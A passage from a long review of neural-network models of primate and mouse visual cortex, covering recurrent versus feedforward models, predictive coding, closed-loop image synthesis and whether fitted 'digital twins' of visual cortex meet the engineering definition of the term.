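The recurrent version is more plausible as a model of the brain. The unrolled chain needs three units where the recurrent version needs one, and with more steps it may need more neurons than fit in a skull. A recurrent network can also run for longer on a hard image. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe one by Courtney Spoerer and colleagues that stopped once it reached a set level of confidence. By changing that level, the researchers could trade speed for accuracy, and the network did about as well as several feedforward networks that each used a fixed amount of computation.

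A deep network can be folded into a loop only if the same operation is useful at every step, which often seems to be the case. Liao and Poggio (2016) found in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex* that a residual network whose blocks shared weights performed about as well as an ordinary one with many more weights.

### CORnet-S and the timing score

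Kubilius and colleagues built CORnet-S on this idea. Its V1 stage processes the image once. The V2 and IT stages each pass their output through the same circuit twice, and the V4 stage does so four times. No area sends feedback to another. The 15-layer network classified 73.1% of ImageNet pictures correctly, more than other networks of similar depth.

CORnet-S had the highest Brain-Score of the networks compared, 0.471. The benchmark by then averaged four parts, including a new one that tested whether a network solved images in the same order as the monkeys' IT cortex. CORnet-S scored 0.25 on that part, while feedforward networks automatically scored zero because their activity doesn't change over time. Without the timing part, the average for CORnet-S would be (4 × 0.471 − 0.25) / 3, or about 0.545. DenseNet-169, a feedforward network, had scored 0.549 on the same three parts in the first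 version of Brain-Score. The loops in CORnet-S therefore put it ahead on timing but left it about level with DenseNet-169 on the other three parts. The timing result is also coarse, because the model's IT stage has only two time steps and can do little more than separate images solved early from those solved late.

The team also tested many variants of the circuit and found that having at least a few recurrent steps mattered most for the scores. Adding more steps or a fifth area didn't help. But each pass through the circuit also makes the computation deeper, so this comparison can't separate the benefit of recurrence from the benefit of depth.

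### Recognition under difficult conditions

*Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* (Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino, 2025) made that separation. In the study, 218 people sorted images into eight categories. Some images were intact, and others had cluttered backgrounds, hidden or missing parts, or scrambled detail. Masking reduced people's accuracy only in the harder conditions, which suggests that recurrent processing helps there. Of the 15 networks tested, nine had lateral connections, feedback connections or both, and six were feedforward. The team built two of the feedforward networks as deeper versions with about as many weights as the largest recurrent networks.

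Most networks with loops recognised objects better than the small networks they were based on, but no better than feedforward networks of similar size. Accuracy rose with the number of weights (correlation 0.69), and loops had no significant effect once the team controlled for size. Agreement with people about which conditions were hard followed the same pattern. VGG-16, a large feedforward network, scored highest on both measures.

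Lateral and feedback connections seemed to make the networks' mistakes less like people's. Larger recurrent networks matched people less well than smaller ones in which categories they confused (correlation −0.84), while feedforward networks showed no such trend. The result is surprising, but it rests on nine related networks that the team read out at a single time step, after a short training schedule that may have favored some designs. Counting weights also hides an advantage of these connections, which add computation without adding neurons.

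### Do layers line up with areas?

If feedback carries information about objects down to early areas, V1 and V4 will contain some of the same information as IT, and a simple pairing of early layers with early areas may fail. *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface* (Sexton and Love, 2022) tested this pairing. It fitted a linear translation from a brain area's activity to the units of one layer in VGG-16, then inserted the translated activity for new images into that layer and let the rest of the network run. If V4 corresponds to a middle layer, activity recorded from V4 while a monkey looks at a car should lead the network to output "car".

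In two human fMRI datasets and one set of macaque recordings, activity from every area, even V1, drove the network best through a late layer. In the macaque data, V4's overall firing first helped to predict IT's, as expected from a forward sweep, but information about the object's category appeared to travel first from IT to V4. Sexton and Love conclude that long feedback connections deliver this information to early areas, where most of the activity still reflects simple image properties.

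The recordings may be too sparse to set the activity of an early layer, which has far more units than an experiment has voxels or electrodes. Sexton and Love reply that a claim of correspondence needs data good enough to support it, that the network tends to remove noise instead of amplifying it, and that early layers do pass the test when the input comes from an image. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims that V1 corresponds to an early layer, but a failure with sparse data only leaves that claim unproven. The timing result from V4 and IT is better evidence for feedback than the layer ranking is.

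St-Yves and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by training networks on fMRI data from V1 to V4. One network predicted all four areas through a single chain of layers, and it learned features that followed the order of the areas. Another had a separate branch for each area. It also predicted the areas accurately, but its features had no such order, although the design allowed one. Predicting these areas accurately therefore doesn't require a hierarchy of features. When a model's successive layers match successive areas, the match may result from building the model as a single chain.

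Many recent networks don't even have that order. *Brain hierarchy score* (Nonaka, Majima and colleagues, 2021) measured how well the order of a network's layers matched the order of human visual areas. Across 29 pretrained networks, those better at image recognition had lower scores. A close match seemed to depend on a single forward path and on units that combine information from large parts of the image.

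Topographic models instead change the position of the units. Neighbouring neurons in the cortex tend to prefer similar things, but a CNN's units aren't arranged this way. In 2025 Zejin Lu, Tim Kietzmann and colleagues published a network that arranges its units on sheets, gives each unit its own weights and penalises large differences between neighbours. After training on object recognition, it had smooth maps of preferred orientation and clusters of units that preferred particular categories. Its accuracy also varied across the image in a more human-like way than a CNN's did. The network is feedforward, so realistic maps can form without recurrent connections.

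### What feedback might carry

Researchers who agree that feedback matters disagree about what it does. Peters and colleagues, a team that includes supporters of both main views, describe the disagreement. On the discriminative view, the visual system learns a direct route from the image to useful properties, such as an object's category or size, and feedback adds processing steps along this route. Kar and colleagues interpret the late responses in IT this way. On the generative view, the brain has a model of how things in the world produce images and looks for the causes that best explain what the eyes receive, and feedback carries the model's predictions.

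Peters and colleagues use a bear as an example, because a toy bear nearby and a real bear far away can produce much the same image. Suppose that the image is three times as likely to come from a real bear as from a toy, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2. In a child's bedroom, where perhaps 1% of bears are real, the probability that this one is real is

(0.6 × 0.01) / (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.99) ≈ 0.03.

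In a forest where 95% of bears are real, the same calculation gives 0.98. A generative system combines its knowledge of the place with the image in this way. But a feedforward network trained on enough pictures of bedrooms and forests could learn to give the same two answers directly.

For this reason Peters and colleagues treat whether a model has loops and whether it is generative as separate questions. A discriminative model can have loops, and a feedforward network can in principle approximate the results of a generative model. They suspect that the brain combines discriminative and generative methods. Correct answers on hard images and evidence that IT needs more time therefore can't settle whether the brain uses one method or both.

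Predictive coding, the best-known generative proposal, claims more specifically that each area predicts the activity of the area below it and that the lower area sends back only the error. *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream* (2018) found that the changing responses to still images were consistent with such error signals.

### A network that predicts the next frame

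Ye, Wessel and Franken (2025), in *Brain-like border ownership signals support prediction of natural videos*, looked for border ownership signals, a known property of visual cortex, in PredNet, a four-layer recurrent network based on predictive coding. At each step, predictions pass down from the top layer to the bottom layer, which predicts the next frame of a video, and the errors pass back up. PredNet learned from videos shot by car-mounted cameras.

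Some neurons in V2 and V4 signal border ownership. They fire more to an edge when the object it belongs to lies on a particular side, even if the image inside their receptive field is identical. This helps separate an object from its background. Ye and colleagues presented PredNet with squares on either side of an edge. In the error modules of the upper three layers, 20% to 40% of the units whose receptive fields contained only that edge signalled border ownership, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

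These units shared several properties with the real neurons. Their preference held for squares of different sizes and positions, and it persisted for a while after the rest of the square disappeared. Silencing them worsened PredNet's predictions of moving squares more than silencing other units did. When the researchers trained the same architecture on sequences of identical frames, border-ownership units were no more common than expected by chance.

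That control shows that PredNet's loops are not enough by themselves and that learning to predict a changing scene matters. Ye and colleagues didn't train a feedforward network on the same videos, so they can't say whether the loops are necessary. They cite an earlier study in which a feedforward network also developed border-ownership signals, but those signals depended on differences inside the receptive field, unlike the signals in biological neurons.

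PredNet also differs from the cortex in its details. Parts of a square on the preferred side tend to excite real neurons weakly, but they often suppressed PredNet's units, though less than parts on the other side did. A single step of the network also can't represent a single trip around a loop in the brain, because the training videos had a frame every 100 milliseconds and neurons signal border ownership in less time than that. PredNet gives a good reason why border-ownership neurons might be useful, but it doesn't identify the circuit that produces them.

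### Telling a loop from extra depth

Lateral and feedback connections have raised alignment mostly in measurements that follow activity over time, such as IT's late responses and the changing matrices from MEG. On responses averaged over a whole presentation, CORnet-S scored about the same as a good feedforward network. In Maniquet and colleagues' experiment, adding loops improved recognition about as much as making the model larger would have, and it did not make the errors more like human ones. A test of whether a model's loops matter should therefore score its responses at each moment and compare them with those of a feedforward model of the same size.

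A modeller could still unroll the recurrence, assigning one layer of a deep feedforward network to V4's early response and a later layer to the late response of the same neurons. But that model is already a recurrent network whose weights change from one step to the next. Real connections probably change little within a tenth of a second, so a recurrent network with the same weights at every step is the better hypothesis. Researchers could test it by fitting the early and late responses together and checking whether one set of weights predicts both as well as two sets do.

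Experimenters have to interrupt a loop to find out whether it is responsible. If information about an object's category reaches V4 from IT, silencing IT should remove that information from V4's late activity and leave the first response intact. A model with feedback from IT to V4 predicts this, while CORnet-S, which has loops only within areas, predicts no change in V4. By the same reasoning, the prefrontal experiment already shows that CORnet-S lacks part of the relevant circuit. Kar and colleagues' list of solution times allows a more demanding test, because it can be used to predict which individual images an animal should fail to recognise when the correct loop is silenced.

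Recordings at several depths of the cortex could also help show where a late signal in V4 comes from. Feedback fibres end mostly outside layer 4, so a late signal that first appears in the upper or deep layers probably came from a higher area. If it first appears in layer 4, a slower feedforward route is more likely.

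## How a digital twin of visual cortex is built and tested

Researchers build a functional digital twin to reproduce how one particular animal's neurons respond, without specifying which circuits produce the responses. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) describe how they built and tested twins of the mouse visual cortex.

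### Mice watching films

The team used calcium imaging to record about 135,000 excitatory neurons in the visual cortex of 14 awake mice, six or seven times a second. Each mouse stood on a treadmill with its head held still and a monitor 15 centimetres from its left eye, while a camera tracked its pupil. Andreas Tolias, the study's senior author, told Stanford Medicine that "nobody makes Hollywood movies for mice" (Bai, 2025, *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research*). The films the mice watched included many action scenes because movement strongly excites a mouse's visual system.

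### Four modules

The network has four modules. It takes in the film and measurements of the mouse's behaviour, and predicts the activity of every recorded neuron about 30 times a second.

The perspective module estimates the image that reaches the retina, because the same frame looks different when the eye moves. A small network converts the pupil's position into three angles of eye rotation. The module then traces rays from the retina to the monitor and samples the brightness where each ray lands. If the monitor is 15 centimetres away, a ten-degree turn of the eye shifts the point it faces by 15 × tan 10°, or about 2.6 centimetres.

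The modulation module accounts for the animal's state. It is a small recurrent network that takes in running speed, pupil size and how fast pupil size is changing, and summarises them in eight numbers.

The core does most of the computing. Its convolutional filters cover a patch of the image over several successive frames, so they can detect movement, but they never use future frames. A recurrent stage combines their output with the behavioural summary and its own earlier activity to produce 512 feature maps.

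The readout gives each neuron a position in the image and one weight per feature map. The predicted response is

r = exp(w · h + b),

where h is the list of 512 feature values at the neuron's position, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Each neuron therefore adds only 515 numbers to the model: 512 weights, two coordinates and the constant.

Training adjusts all four modules together to minimise the sum of r − y log r over neurons and moments, where r is the predicted response and y is the recorded one. If y is 2, the expression is 0.61 for a correct prediction, 1 for a prediction of 1 and 1.23 for a prediction of 4. Replacing this measure with the squared error lowered accuracy by 9.6%, while removing the perspective module lowered it by only 2.3% and removing the modulation module by 2.8%. Wang and colleagues credit most of their progress to having more data. But the design also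 helped, since their model was 25 to 46% more accurate than the best earlier model of this kind when they trained both on the same recordings.

### One core for many mice

A mouse stays attentive and a microscope stays steady for only about an hour, so the team pooled over 900 minutes of responses to video from eight mice, covering about 66,000 neurons in six visual areas. They trained a single core on all of this data, then froze its weights. For each of four new mice, they fitted only the other three modules, using 4 to 76 minutes of that mouse's responses to video. As a control, they trained a complete network from scratch on the same 4 to 76 minutes.

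Accuracy was the median correlation across neurons between predicted and recorded responses, corrected for the noise ceiling. The networks trained from scratch needed more than 60 minutes of data to exceed 0.65 in all four mice, while those with the frozen core needed less than 30 minutes. The core's features, learned from eight mice, evidently suited the other four too.

The team also tested five kinds of stimulus that were absent from all the network's training data: still photographs, drifting striped patches, flashing dots, moving noise and fields of dots that drift together. Networks with the frozen core predicted responses to all five better than the controls did. For the striped patches, they passed a median correlation of 0.55 with 16 minutes of film, while the controls needed over an hour. Predicting responses to new kinds of stimulus is harder than predicting responses to new clips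 of the same kind, and earlier models trained on films did poorly on artificial stimuli. But a correlation of 0.55 corresponds to only about 30% of the repeatable variance. Every test used a mouse with its head held still, and Wang and colleagues list testing freely moving animals as a next step.

### Does the twin prefer the same things as the mouse?

To compare preferred orientations, the team showed moving noise in 16 directions to three new mice and to their twins, about 30,000 neurons in all. They measured how selective each neuron was with the index

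|Σ r(θ) e^(2iθ)| / Σ r(θ),

where r(θ) is the average response to direction θ. The index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every orientation and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one.

For neurons whose index in the model exceeded 0.5, the preferred orientations in the twin and the mouse differed by a median of 4 degrees. With a threshold of 0.3, the median difference was 7 degrees. Random guessing would give a median difference of 45 degrees. The tested directions were 22.5 degrees apart, so the finer estimates come from fitting smooth curves to both sets of responses.

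This is good agreement, but only 11% of neurons passed the stricter threshold and 43% the looser one. Both thresholds used the twin's selectivity, so they left out any neuron that is sharply tuned in the mouse but not in the twin. Most neurons responded to the flashing dots without much spatial selectivity, but for the strongly selective ones, the twin's preferred location was within about 2 degrees of the mouse's.

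### Anatomy from the readout weights

One twin models a mouse from the MICrONS project that is no longer alive. Researchers recorded more than 70,000 of its neurons, then sliced up a cubic millimetre of its visual cortex and used an electron microscope to reconstruct the cells and their synapses. Each recording session provided only about 42 minutes of usable training data. With the frozen core, median accuracy for these sessions ranged from 0.58 to 0.76, compared with 0.48 to 0.65 for networks trained from scratch.

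Because the team had the anatomy of this mouse, they could check whether a neuron's readout reflects its cell type and location. The fitted positions reproduced the known map of the visual field across the cortex. A simple classifier given only a neuron's 512 weights correctly identified its visual area (out of four) 68% of the time, where chance is 25%, and its excitatory cell type (out of 11) 32% of the time, where chance is 9%.

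The cell-type classifier could have been detecting noise, because the types lie at different depths and recordings get noisier with depth. The team therefore compared a classifier given only depth with one given both depth and the weights, and the second fitted significantly better. This shows that the weights add some information beyond depth, but a significance test on more than 16,000 neurons doesn't show how much.

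The result shows that cells with different anatomy respond to films differently, and that the weights capture some of those differences. It does not mean that the network is wired like the cortex. A companion study of the same mouse used the twin's weights to examine which neurons connect. According to Bai, neurons were more likely to connect with others that respond to the same kind of stimulus than with others that respond to the same part of the scene.

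### Letting the model design the image

In a closed-loop experiment, researchers record an animal's responses, fit a model, use it to design an image meant to have a particular effect, and then show that image to the same animal. This is a demanding test because the design process can easily produce a strange image for which the model's predictions are badly wrong.

Walker, Sinz and their colleagues introduced the method for mouse V1 in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019). On the first day, they showed 5,000 photographs to each of five mice and recorded more than 2,000 neurons per mouse. They then trained a three-layer CNN to predict the responses and picked 150 neurons in each mouse that responded reliably and that the model predicted reasonably well. For each neuron, they searched for its "most exciting input". They started with a random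 image, calculated how changing each pixel would affect the model neuron's response, adjusted all the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeated this until the response stopped rising.

A linear-nonlinear model has a single filter, and among images of equal norm, the one that excites it most is proportional to that filter. Suppose an image has two pixels, a and b, and the model computes max(0, 2a − b). Among images with a² + b² = 1, the response is highest at a = 0.89 and b = −0.45, which is proportional to the filter (2, −1). If V1 neurons worked this way, their most exciting inputs would look like their filters, which many textbooks picture as striped patches. The most exciting inputs found with the CNN instead contained corners, checkerboards and curved strokes.

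Over the following days, the mice saw these images. Of the 750 neurons, 569 responded more strongly to the CNN's image than to the filter of a linear-nonlinear model. The difference was statistically significant for 228 of them, while ten neurons responded significantly more to the filter. In one mouse, 131 of 150 neurons responded more to the CNN's image than to the best striped patch, and 114 responded more than to the best match among 5,000 new photographs, cropped to the same size. The model predicted all of these neurons well, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work for the rest.

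In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used models to synthesize images and tested them on neurons in macaque V4. According to *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, which reuses their data, they recorded from three monkeys and built a predictive model of each recording site from the internal activity of AlexNet, rather than training a network on the neurons. The synthetic images drove V4 sites beyond the levels that natural images produced. The team could also control sites largely independently, even when their receptive fields overlapped, although they described the method as "not yet perfect". One team member told Neuroscience News, in *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity*, that the model was useful whether or not anyone understood how it worked.

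### Steering IT with small changes

DiCarlo's laboratory has since applied the method to IT. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tried to raise activity at chosen sites without affecting neighbouring ones, by changing ordinary photographs in ways a viewer would barely notice. They recorded about ten sites on the first day and overnight fitted a regression from the IT layer of a ventral-stream model to those sites. They then used the model to alter a new set of photographs, and showed the monkeys the originals and the altered versions the next day.

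Each recording site picks up several cells. One site fired at 54 to 294 spikes per second in response to the original photographs and averaged 514 in response to the altered ones. In four experiments on three monkeys, the team tried to produce more general patterns of activity across ten sites. The average shift in the intended direction was 2.7 standard deviations of the sites' normal activity, about two and a half times as large as the unintended change.

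The model had predicted a larger effect and fewer side effects than were observed. It was better at ranking patterns by how hard they would be to produce, and its ranking was mostly correct. This may be enough for an experimenter deciding what to try, but anyone who needs a precise amount of activity would still have to measure it in the animal.

### Receptive fields in two parts

A neuron's most exciting input doesn't show how much an image can change before the neuron stops responding strongly. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) used a model to generate 20 images for each mouse V1 neuron. The images had to differ from one another as much as possible, but each had to evoke at least 85% of the model's response to the most exciting input.

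For many neurons, which the team called "bipartite", one part of the receptive field kept the same pattern in all 20 images, while the other part could show any crop from a particular texture. When the mice saw these images, 500 neurons responded on average 75% as strongly as they did to their most exciting inputs, somewhat less than the model predicted. As a control, the team used natural image patches that were closer to the most exciting input, pixel by pixel, than the designed images were. These evoked only 63% of the response to the designed images, so pixel similarity alone does not explain the neurons' responses.

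They then tested the two-part description. Images built from a fixed pattern plus texture crops evoked 86% of the response to the original designed images, and images made of texture crops alone evoked 31%. The designed images were also similar when the team changed the model's architecture, which makes it less likely that the two parts are a quirk of one network.

Ding and colleagues suggest that these neurons help the mouse find object edges, because one part often prefers coarse detail and the other fine detail. The evidence for this is weaker because the test images were run through the model, not shown to mice. They were over a million crops of bird photographs, and versions with the birds and backgrounds replaced by stripes.

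Searches on this scale are the main practical reason to build a twin. In another part of the study, the team screened 41 million natural image crops and found that only 0.006% drove a model neuron as strongly as the designed images did. Showing the mice the same crops at the experiment's rate of about one image every 0.9 seconds would take over a year without a break.

The study also used the MICrONS mouse. Because that mouse could no longer be shown images, the team ran still photographs through Wang and colleagues' digital twin of it, trained a second network on the twin's predictions, and used the second network to design images. Each of these steps could introduce errors, so the team repeated the procedure in three living mice. The resulting images evoked 80% of the response to the most exciting input, compared with a predicted 85%. In the MICrONS mouse's reconstructed tissue, neurons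 that received a connection tended to tolerate more variation in the image than the neurons that sent it.

A closed loop can also work without a fitted model. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, researchers recorded from monkeys' V1, V4 and IT and used one neuron's firing rate to guide an image generator. The neuron's response to each image served as its score, and the generator's next batch was based on those scores. This avoids a model's errors, but the speed of the search is limited by how fast the monkey can view images.

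### Twins of monkey V4

Several groups have built models of monkey V4 that they call "digital twins", and they have tested them to different degrees. Willeke and colleagues, in *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, used recordings of over 1,200 single neurons from two monkeys. Their twin had the same design as those of Karantzas and colleagues, a pretrained ResNet-50 with a readout for each neuron. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with the neurons' mean responses. In the closed-loop test, the most exciting images drew stronger responses than the best natural crops, but the test covered only 55 neurons from one monkey, and the team had picked the best-predicted neurons of each session.

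Willeke's team also found that V4 neurons fall into groups that resemble the features of artificial networks. An eLife reviewer thought this "may be a bit circular", since the images came from such a network. Reviewers also asked whether another architecture would give the same groups. Ding and colleagues ran that check for their mouse neurons, and it is the obvious next step for the V4 neurons.

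Researchers also use the term "digital twin" for a model that predicts V4 activity patch by patch. *Large-scale calcium imaging reveals a systematic V4 map for encoding natural scenes* (2024) built the model from recordings of macaques viewing tens of thousands of photographs, and checked its map of preferred features with further imaging, some of it at single-cell resolution.

*Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes* then used this twin for an experiment without any new recordings. The researchers showed it outline shapes, textures and about 30,000 images of solid objects. Patches that preferred outline shapes also tended to prefer solid, shaded surfaces, while patches that preferred textures tended to prefer flat ones. This finding is a prediction about V4 until someone tests a sample of the objects in a monkey, because the twin learned from natural photographs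 and the objects were computer-rendered on plain backgrounds. Wang and colleagues tested this kind of generalization to new types of images in mice.

### Who says "twin", and about what

In 2019, Tolias called the model of Walker and Sinz an "avatar" of the visual system, on which researchers could run almost unlimited experiments before returning to real brains (ScienceBlog, *Deep neural networks uncover what the brain likes to see*). By 2022 the term "digital twin" had appeared in a paper's title, *Digital twin reveals combinatorial code of non-linear computations*. That study gave each mouse V1 neuron a "bar code" summarising how it responds to images. Sorting the bar codes revealed a continuum of functions with around 30 peaks.

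Tolias, Fabian Sinz and their collaborators now regularly use the term "digital twin" for models fitted to recordings. The twins let them run more experiments than an animal's lifetime allows and pick the promising ones to test in a real brain. Tolias told Bai that he expects there will eventually be twins of at least parts of the human brain.

DiCarlo uses "digital twin" more broadly. The abstract of his World Wide lecture, *Do contemporary, machine-executable models of primate sensory systems unlock the ability to* (2025), applies the term to the leading models of the ventral stream as a whole, because researchers can run them and observe every part. He wants to use these models to influence the brain through carefully altered images. IT connects to areas such as the amygdala, which may be involved in mood and anxiety, and he hopes such images might one day help patients. So far the evidence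 covers only the activity of IT sites in monkeys, not mood.

The models under this one name learn from different things:

| Model | Brain area | Source of the features | Fitted to the recorded animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker and Sinz | Mouse V1 | Recordings from mice | Whole network |
| Wang and colleagues | Mouse V1 and higher areas | Recordings from eight other mice | Perspective, modulation and readout |
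| Willeke | Macaque V4, single neurons | Classifying photographs | Readout |
| Gaziv and colleagues | Macaque IT | Training on images | Regression to about ten sites |

*Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex* calls the two approaches data-driven and task-driven and describes both kinds of model as digital twins. At the time of the paper, the most accurate model in mice was data-driven.

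How a twin is trained affects what it can capture about an individual animal. DiCarlo's models learn from images and are not fitted end to end to one animal. Models of two monkeys would share the same network up to its IT layer and could differ only in their regression weights. Wang and colleagues' mouse models also share a core, but that core was trained on responses from mouse neurons, and each mouse gets its own model of how its eyes move and how its behaviour changes its neural responses.

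## Whether these models deserve to be called digital twins

Neuroscientists borrowed the term "digital twin" from engineering, where it has a stricter meaning. In 2002, as Tudor, Shargo and colleagues (2025) recount in *A scoping review of human digital twins in healthcare applications*, Michael Grieves gave a talk at the University of Michigan about managing products over their lifetime. He described a physical object, a virtual copy of it and a link that carries information in both directions. NASA engineers coined the term itself around 2010, for a simulation that would use sensor readings and other records to "mirror the life of its flying twin".

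### The engineering definition

Medical researchers now often use a definition from the US National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), a chapter in a report on research gaps in the field. Under this definition, a digital twin copies the structure, context and behaviour of a natural, engineered or social system and is "dynamically updated with data from its physical twin". It must also make predictions that go beyond the data already collected and that people use to make decisions. The definition calls the two-way interaction between the virtual and the physical "central".

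Suppose an airline has a digital twin of one jet engine. After each flight, engineers update the model with readings from that engine's sensors. The model predicts that a part will soon wear out, mechanics replace the part, and the engineers enter the change into the model. A general model of that type of engine would also be useful, but it wouldn't show how this engine was ageing.

Engineers have other names for models that meet only part of the definition. A digital model has no automatic exchange of data with the real system. A digital shadow takes in data from the system in real time but sends nothing back. Kritzinger and Karner (2018) sorted publications into these categories in *Digital Twin in manufacturing* and found few about full digital twins. Similarly, Tudor and colleagues reviewed 149 health studies that claimed to create or evaluate a digital twin, and only 18 met the National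 Academies' definition, including none of the six neurological models. In one of the 18, the model acted on the patient automatically through a defibrillator, and in the others people carried out its recommendations.

### Scoring the visual-cortex models

The table lists scores for six models. It includes the large V4 model that Cowley and colleagues later compressed, because *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of what AI developers might learn from brains, counts it among the digital twins of visual cortex.

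| Model | Specific to one animal | Updated with new data | Predictions tested on | Sends choices back to the animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker and Sinz, mouse V1 | Yes | No, fitted once | New photographs and synthetic images | Yes, one round |
| Wang and colleagues, living mice | All but the core | No, fitted once | New kinds of stimulus | No |
| Wang and colleagues, MICrONS mouse | All but the core | Impossible, the mouse is dead | Held-out film clips | Impossible |
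| Willeke, macaque V4 | Readout only | No, fitted once | Synthetic images, 55 neurons | Yes, one round |
| Gaziv and colleagues, macaque IT | Regression only | No, fitted overnight | Altered photographs | Yes, one round |
| Cowley and colleagues, macaque V4 | No, pooled from three monkeys | Yes, after many sessions | Photographs and synthetic images | Yes, many rounds |

The six models do best on prediction, since all of them predict responses to images outside their training data, and worse on being specific to one animal. Most of the computation in Wang and colleagues' model happens in a core trained on eight other mice. The hope, according to *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, is that such a core captures "a kind of average sensory system". Modelling an average is a sensible aim, but it is nearly the opposite of copying an individual.

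Researchers pool data from several animals because they can't record from one for long enough. The same survey combined ten earlier studies to estimate how much recording a model needs before it explains 80% of the explainable variance. The estimates were about 3 hours for macaque V1, 8 hours for mouse V1 and 26 hours for macaque V4. These are best-case figures because the test images resembled the training images. A single session with modern electrode probes lasts three or four hours at most. With a model core trained on other animals, two or three hours might be enough, but the resulting models would be, in the survey's words, "static snapshots stitched together from multiple animals".

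The digital-twin claim is weakest on updating. Five of the six models were not updated after the first fit, although an animal's brain keeps changing as it learns and ages. Cowley and colleagues retrained theirs as sessions accumulated, but the electrodes may have picked up different cells each time, so the model represented macaque V4 in general and not a fixed set of neurons in one monkey.

The link from the model back to the animal is stronger than it first appears. The National Academies count it as feedback when a model affects what people measure next, even if a person carries out the decision. Cowley and colleagues' model did this repeatedly when it picked the photographs for the next session. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, the model's images changed the monkey's neural activity directly, which is closer to an engineer's idea of control. Most closed-loop experiments, though,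 complete the loop only once. They fit a category that Tudor and colleagues used for 31 of their 149 studies, a personalised model "used once for decision support".

The National Academies also want each of a twin's predictions to come with a measure of confidence. Visual-cortex models usually output one number per neuron, and researchers handle unreliable predictions by leaving out the neurons that the model predicts badly. The remaining neurons are predicted well on average, but a user still can't tell whether to trust the prediction for a particular strange image. Cowley and colleagues' model could provide something like a confidence measure for each image, because the predictions of its 25 networks differ more for some images than for others.

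That leaves structure, which none of these models copies in any detail. Karen Willcox, who chaired the committee behind the report, and Brittany Segundo, who directed the study, would probably not disqualify them for that. They write in *The role of computational science in digital twins* that an exact replica "is not always necessary or desirable" and that the model should suit its purpose. They consider a model built mainly from data appropriate when data are plentiful and the decisions stay within the conditions the data cover. They recommend a model built on known principles when the twin has to predict far outside those conditions. By these criteria, a model built mainly from data would suit choosing the next image to show a mouse, but not predicting how an injury would affect its vision.

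### Silencing a cell, cutting a connection, changing the task

If a model is the twin of a piece of cortex, people will expect it to respond as the cortex would when someone interferes with it. Suppose neuron A excites neuron B in a mouse, and B responds to a film clip at a rate of 10 normally and 8 when an experimenter silences A. Wang and colleagues' model predicts B's response from the film, the eye's position and the animal's behaviour, but not from A's activity. Switching off A in the model therefore leaves B's predicted rate at 10, and switching off any neuron leaves the predictions for all the others unchanged, whatever the clip. More recordings of the same type wouldn't help, because the model has no path from A to B.

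For the same reason, the model has no connections between recorded neurons that a user could cut. A user can remove weights in the core, but nobody knows which connections in the cortex those weights correspond to, if any. Nor can a user silence a type of inhibitory cell, because the team recorded only excitatory neurons.

Changing the task causes a different problem. The mouse model takes in running speed and pupil size, so it can follow some changes in alertness. It has no input for what the animal is trying to do, and the mice in these experiments had no task to perform. The problem is worse for V4, where neurons often respond more strongly to a picture when the monkey is paying attention to it. A ResNet-50 with fixed weights and a readout predicts the same response either way.

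Modellers could fix part of this by silencing some neurons with light while recording from others, and giving the network the list of silenced cells as an extra input. The network might then learn to predict the effects of silencing other cells of the same type. But so far, all the closed-loop tests of these models have changed the image rather than manipulating neurons directly.

### Equally good predictions from different codes

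Models with equal scores can have different internal workings, which matters when researchers look inside a twin for clues about the cortex. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) tested how much those workings vary among models with the same training. They trained eight models to predict V1 activity in three mice running freely in an arena. Each model passed five frames of video through a visual encoder and then a recurrent stage, and only the encoder's architecture differed.

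The team then froze the models and trained simple linear classifiers on their outputs. One test was to sort striped patterns into eight tilts, where guessing gives 12.5%. By the usual standard, two of the models predicted the neurons almost equally well, with an average correlation of 0.527 for the model with the encoder from an earlier mouse study and 0.533 for the one with the compact SqueezeNet encoder. They also scored about the same on detecting a faint target, at 0.908 and 0.906. But the classifier identified the tilt 77.6% of the time from the older encoder and only 61.4% of the time from SqueezeNet. A researcher using these models to study how easily other areas could read tilt from V1 would get a different answer from each.

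The SqueezeNet figure in this comparison has a margin of about nine points across three training runs. The classifier also read the encoder's output before the recurrent stage, so some information about tilt may have been present in a form that a linear classifier can't use. The test compares the models with each other, so it doesn't show which one is closer to the mouse. Prediction scores were still informative, since across all eight models, those that predicted neurons better also tended to represent tilt more accessibly (correlation 0.79). Lima and colleagues recommend testing a twin's internal representations as well as its predictions, and state that twins "are not circuit-level mechanistic models of cortex".

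### Right about neurons, wrong about populations

In *Beyond Single Neurons* (2025), Liscai, Luconi and colleagues found a problem in the output itself. They trained a convolutional network on over 75,000 neurons from the MICrONS mouse, and its single-neuron accuracy was comparable to that of Wang and colleagues' model trained on the same mouse alone. They then used the network to repeat two published experiments on other mice.

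In one of these, from 2019, Carsen Stringer and colleagues showed mice thousands of images and ranked the dimensions of V1's activity by how much variance each carried. The variance of the kth dimension was roughly proportional to k^(−α). For natural images, α was 1.04 in the mice and 0.82 in the network. If the rule held from the first dimension, the hundredth would carry 1/120 as much variance as the first in the mice, but 1/44 as much in the network.

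The difference affects how the model behaves. Stringer and colleagues had shown mathematically that when the variance falls off too slowly, tiny changes in an image can cause abrupt changes in the population's response. The limit on how slowly it can fall depends on the variety of the images, and below an α of 1 the code isn't continuous. The mice's responses were just within the limit for smoothness, but the network's were well past it, so two nearly identical photographs could produce quite different patterns of predicted activity.

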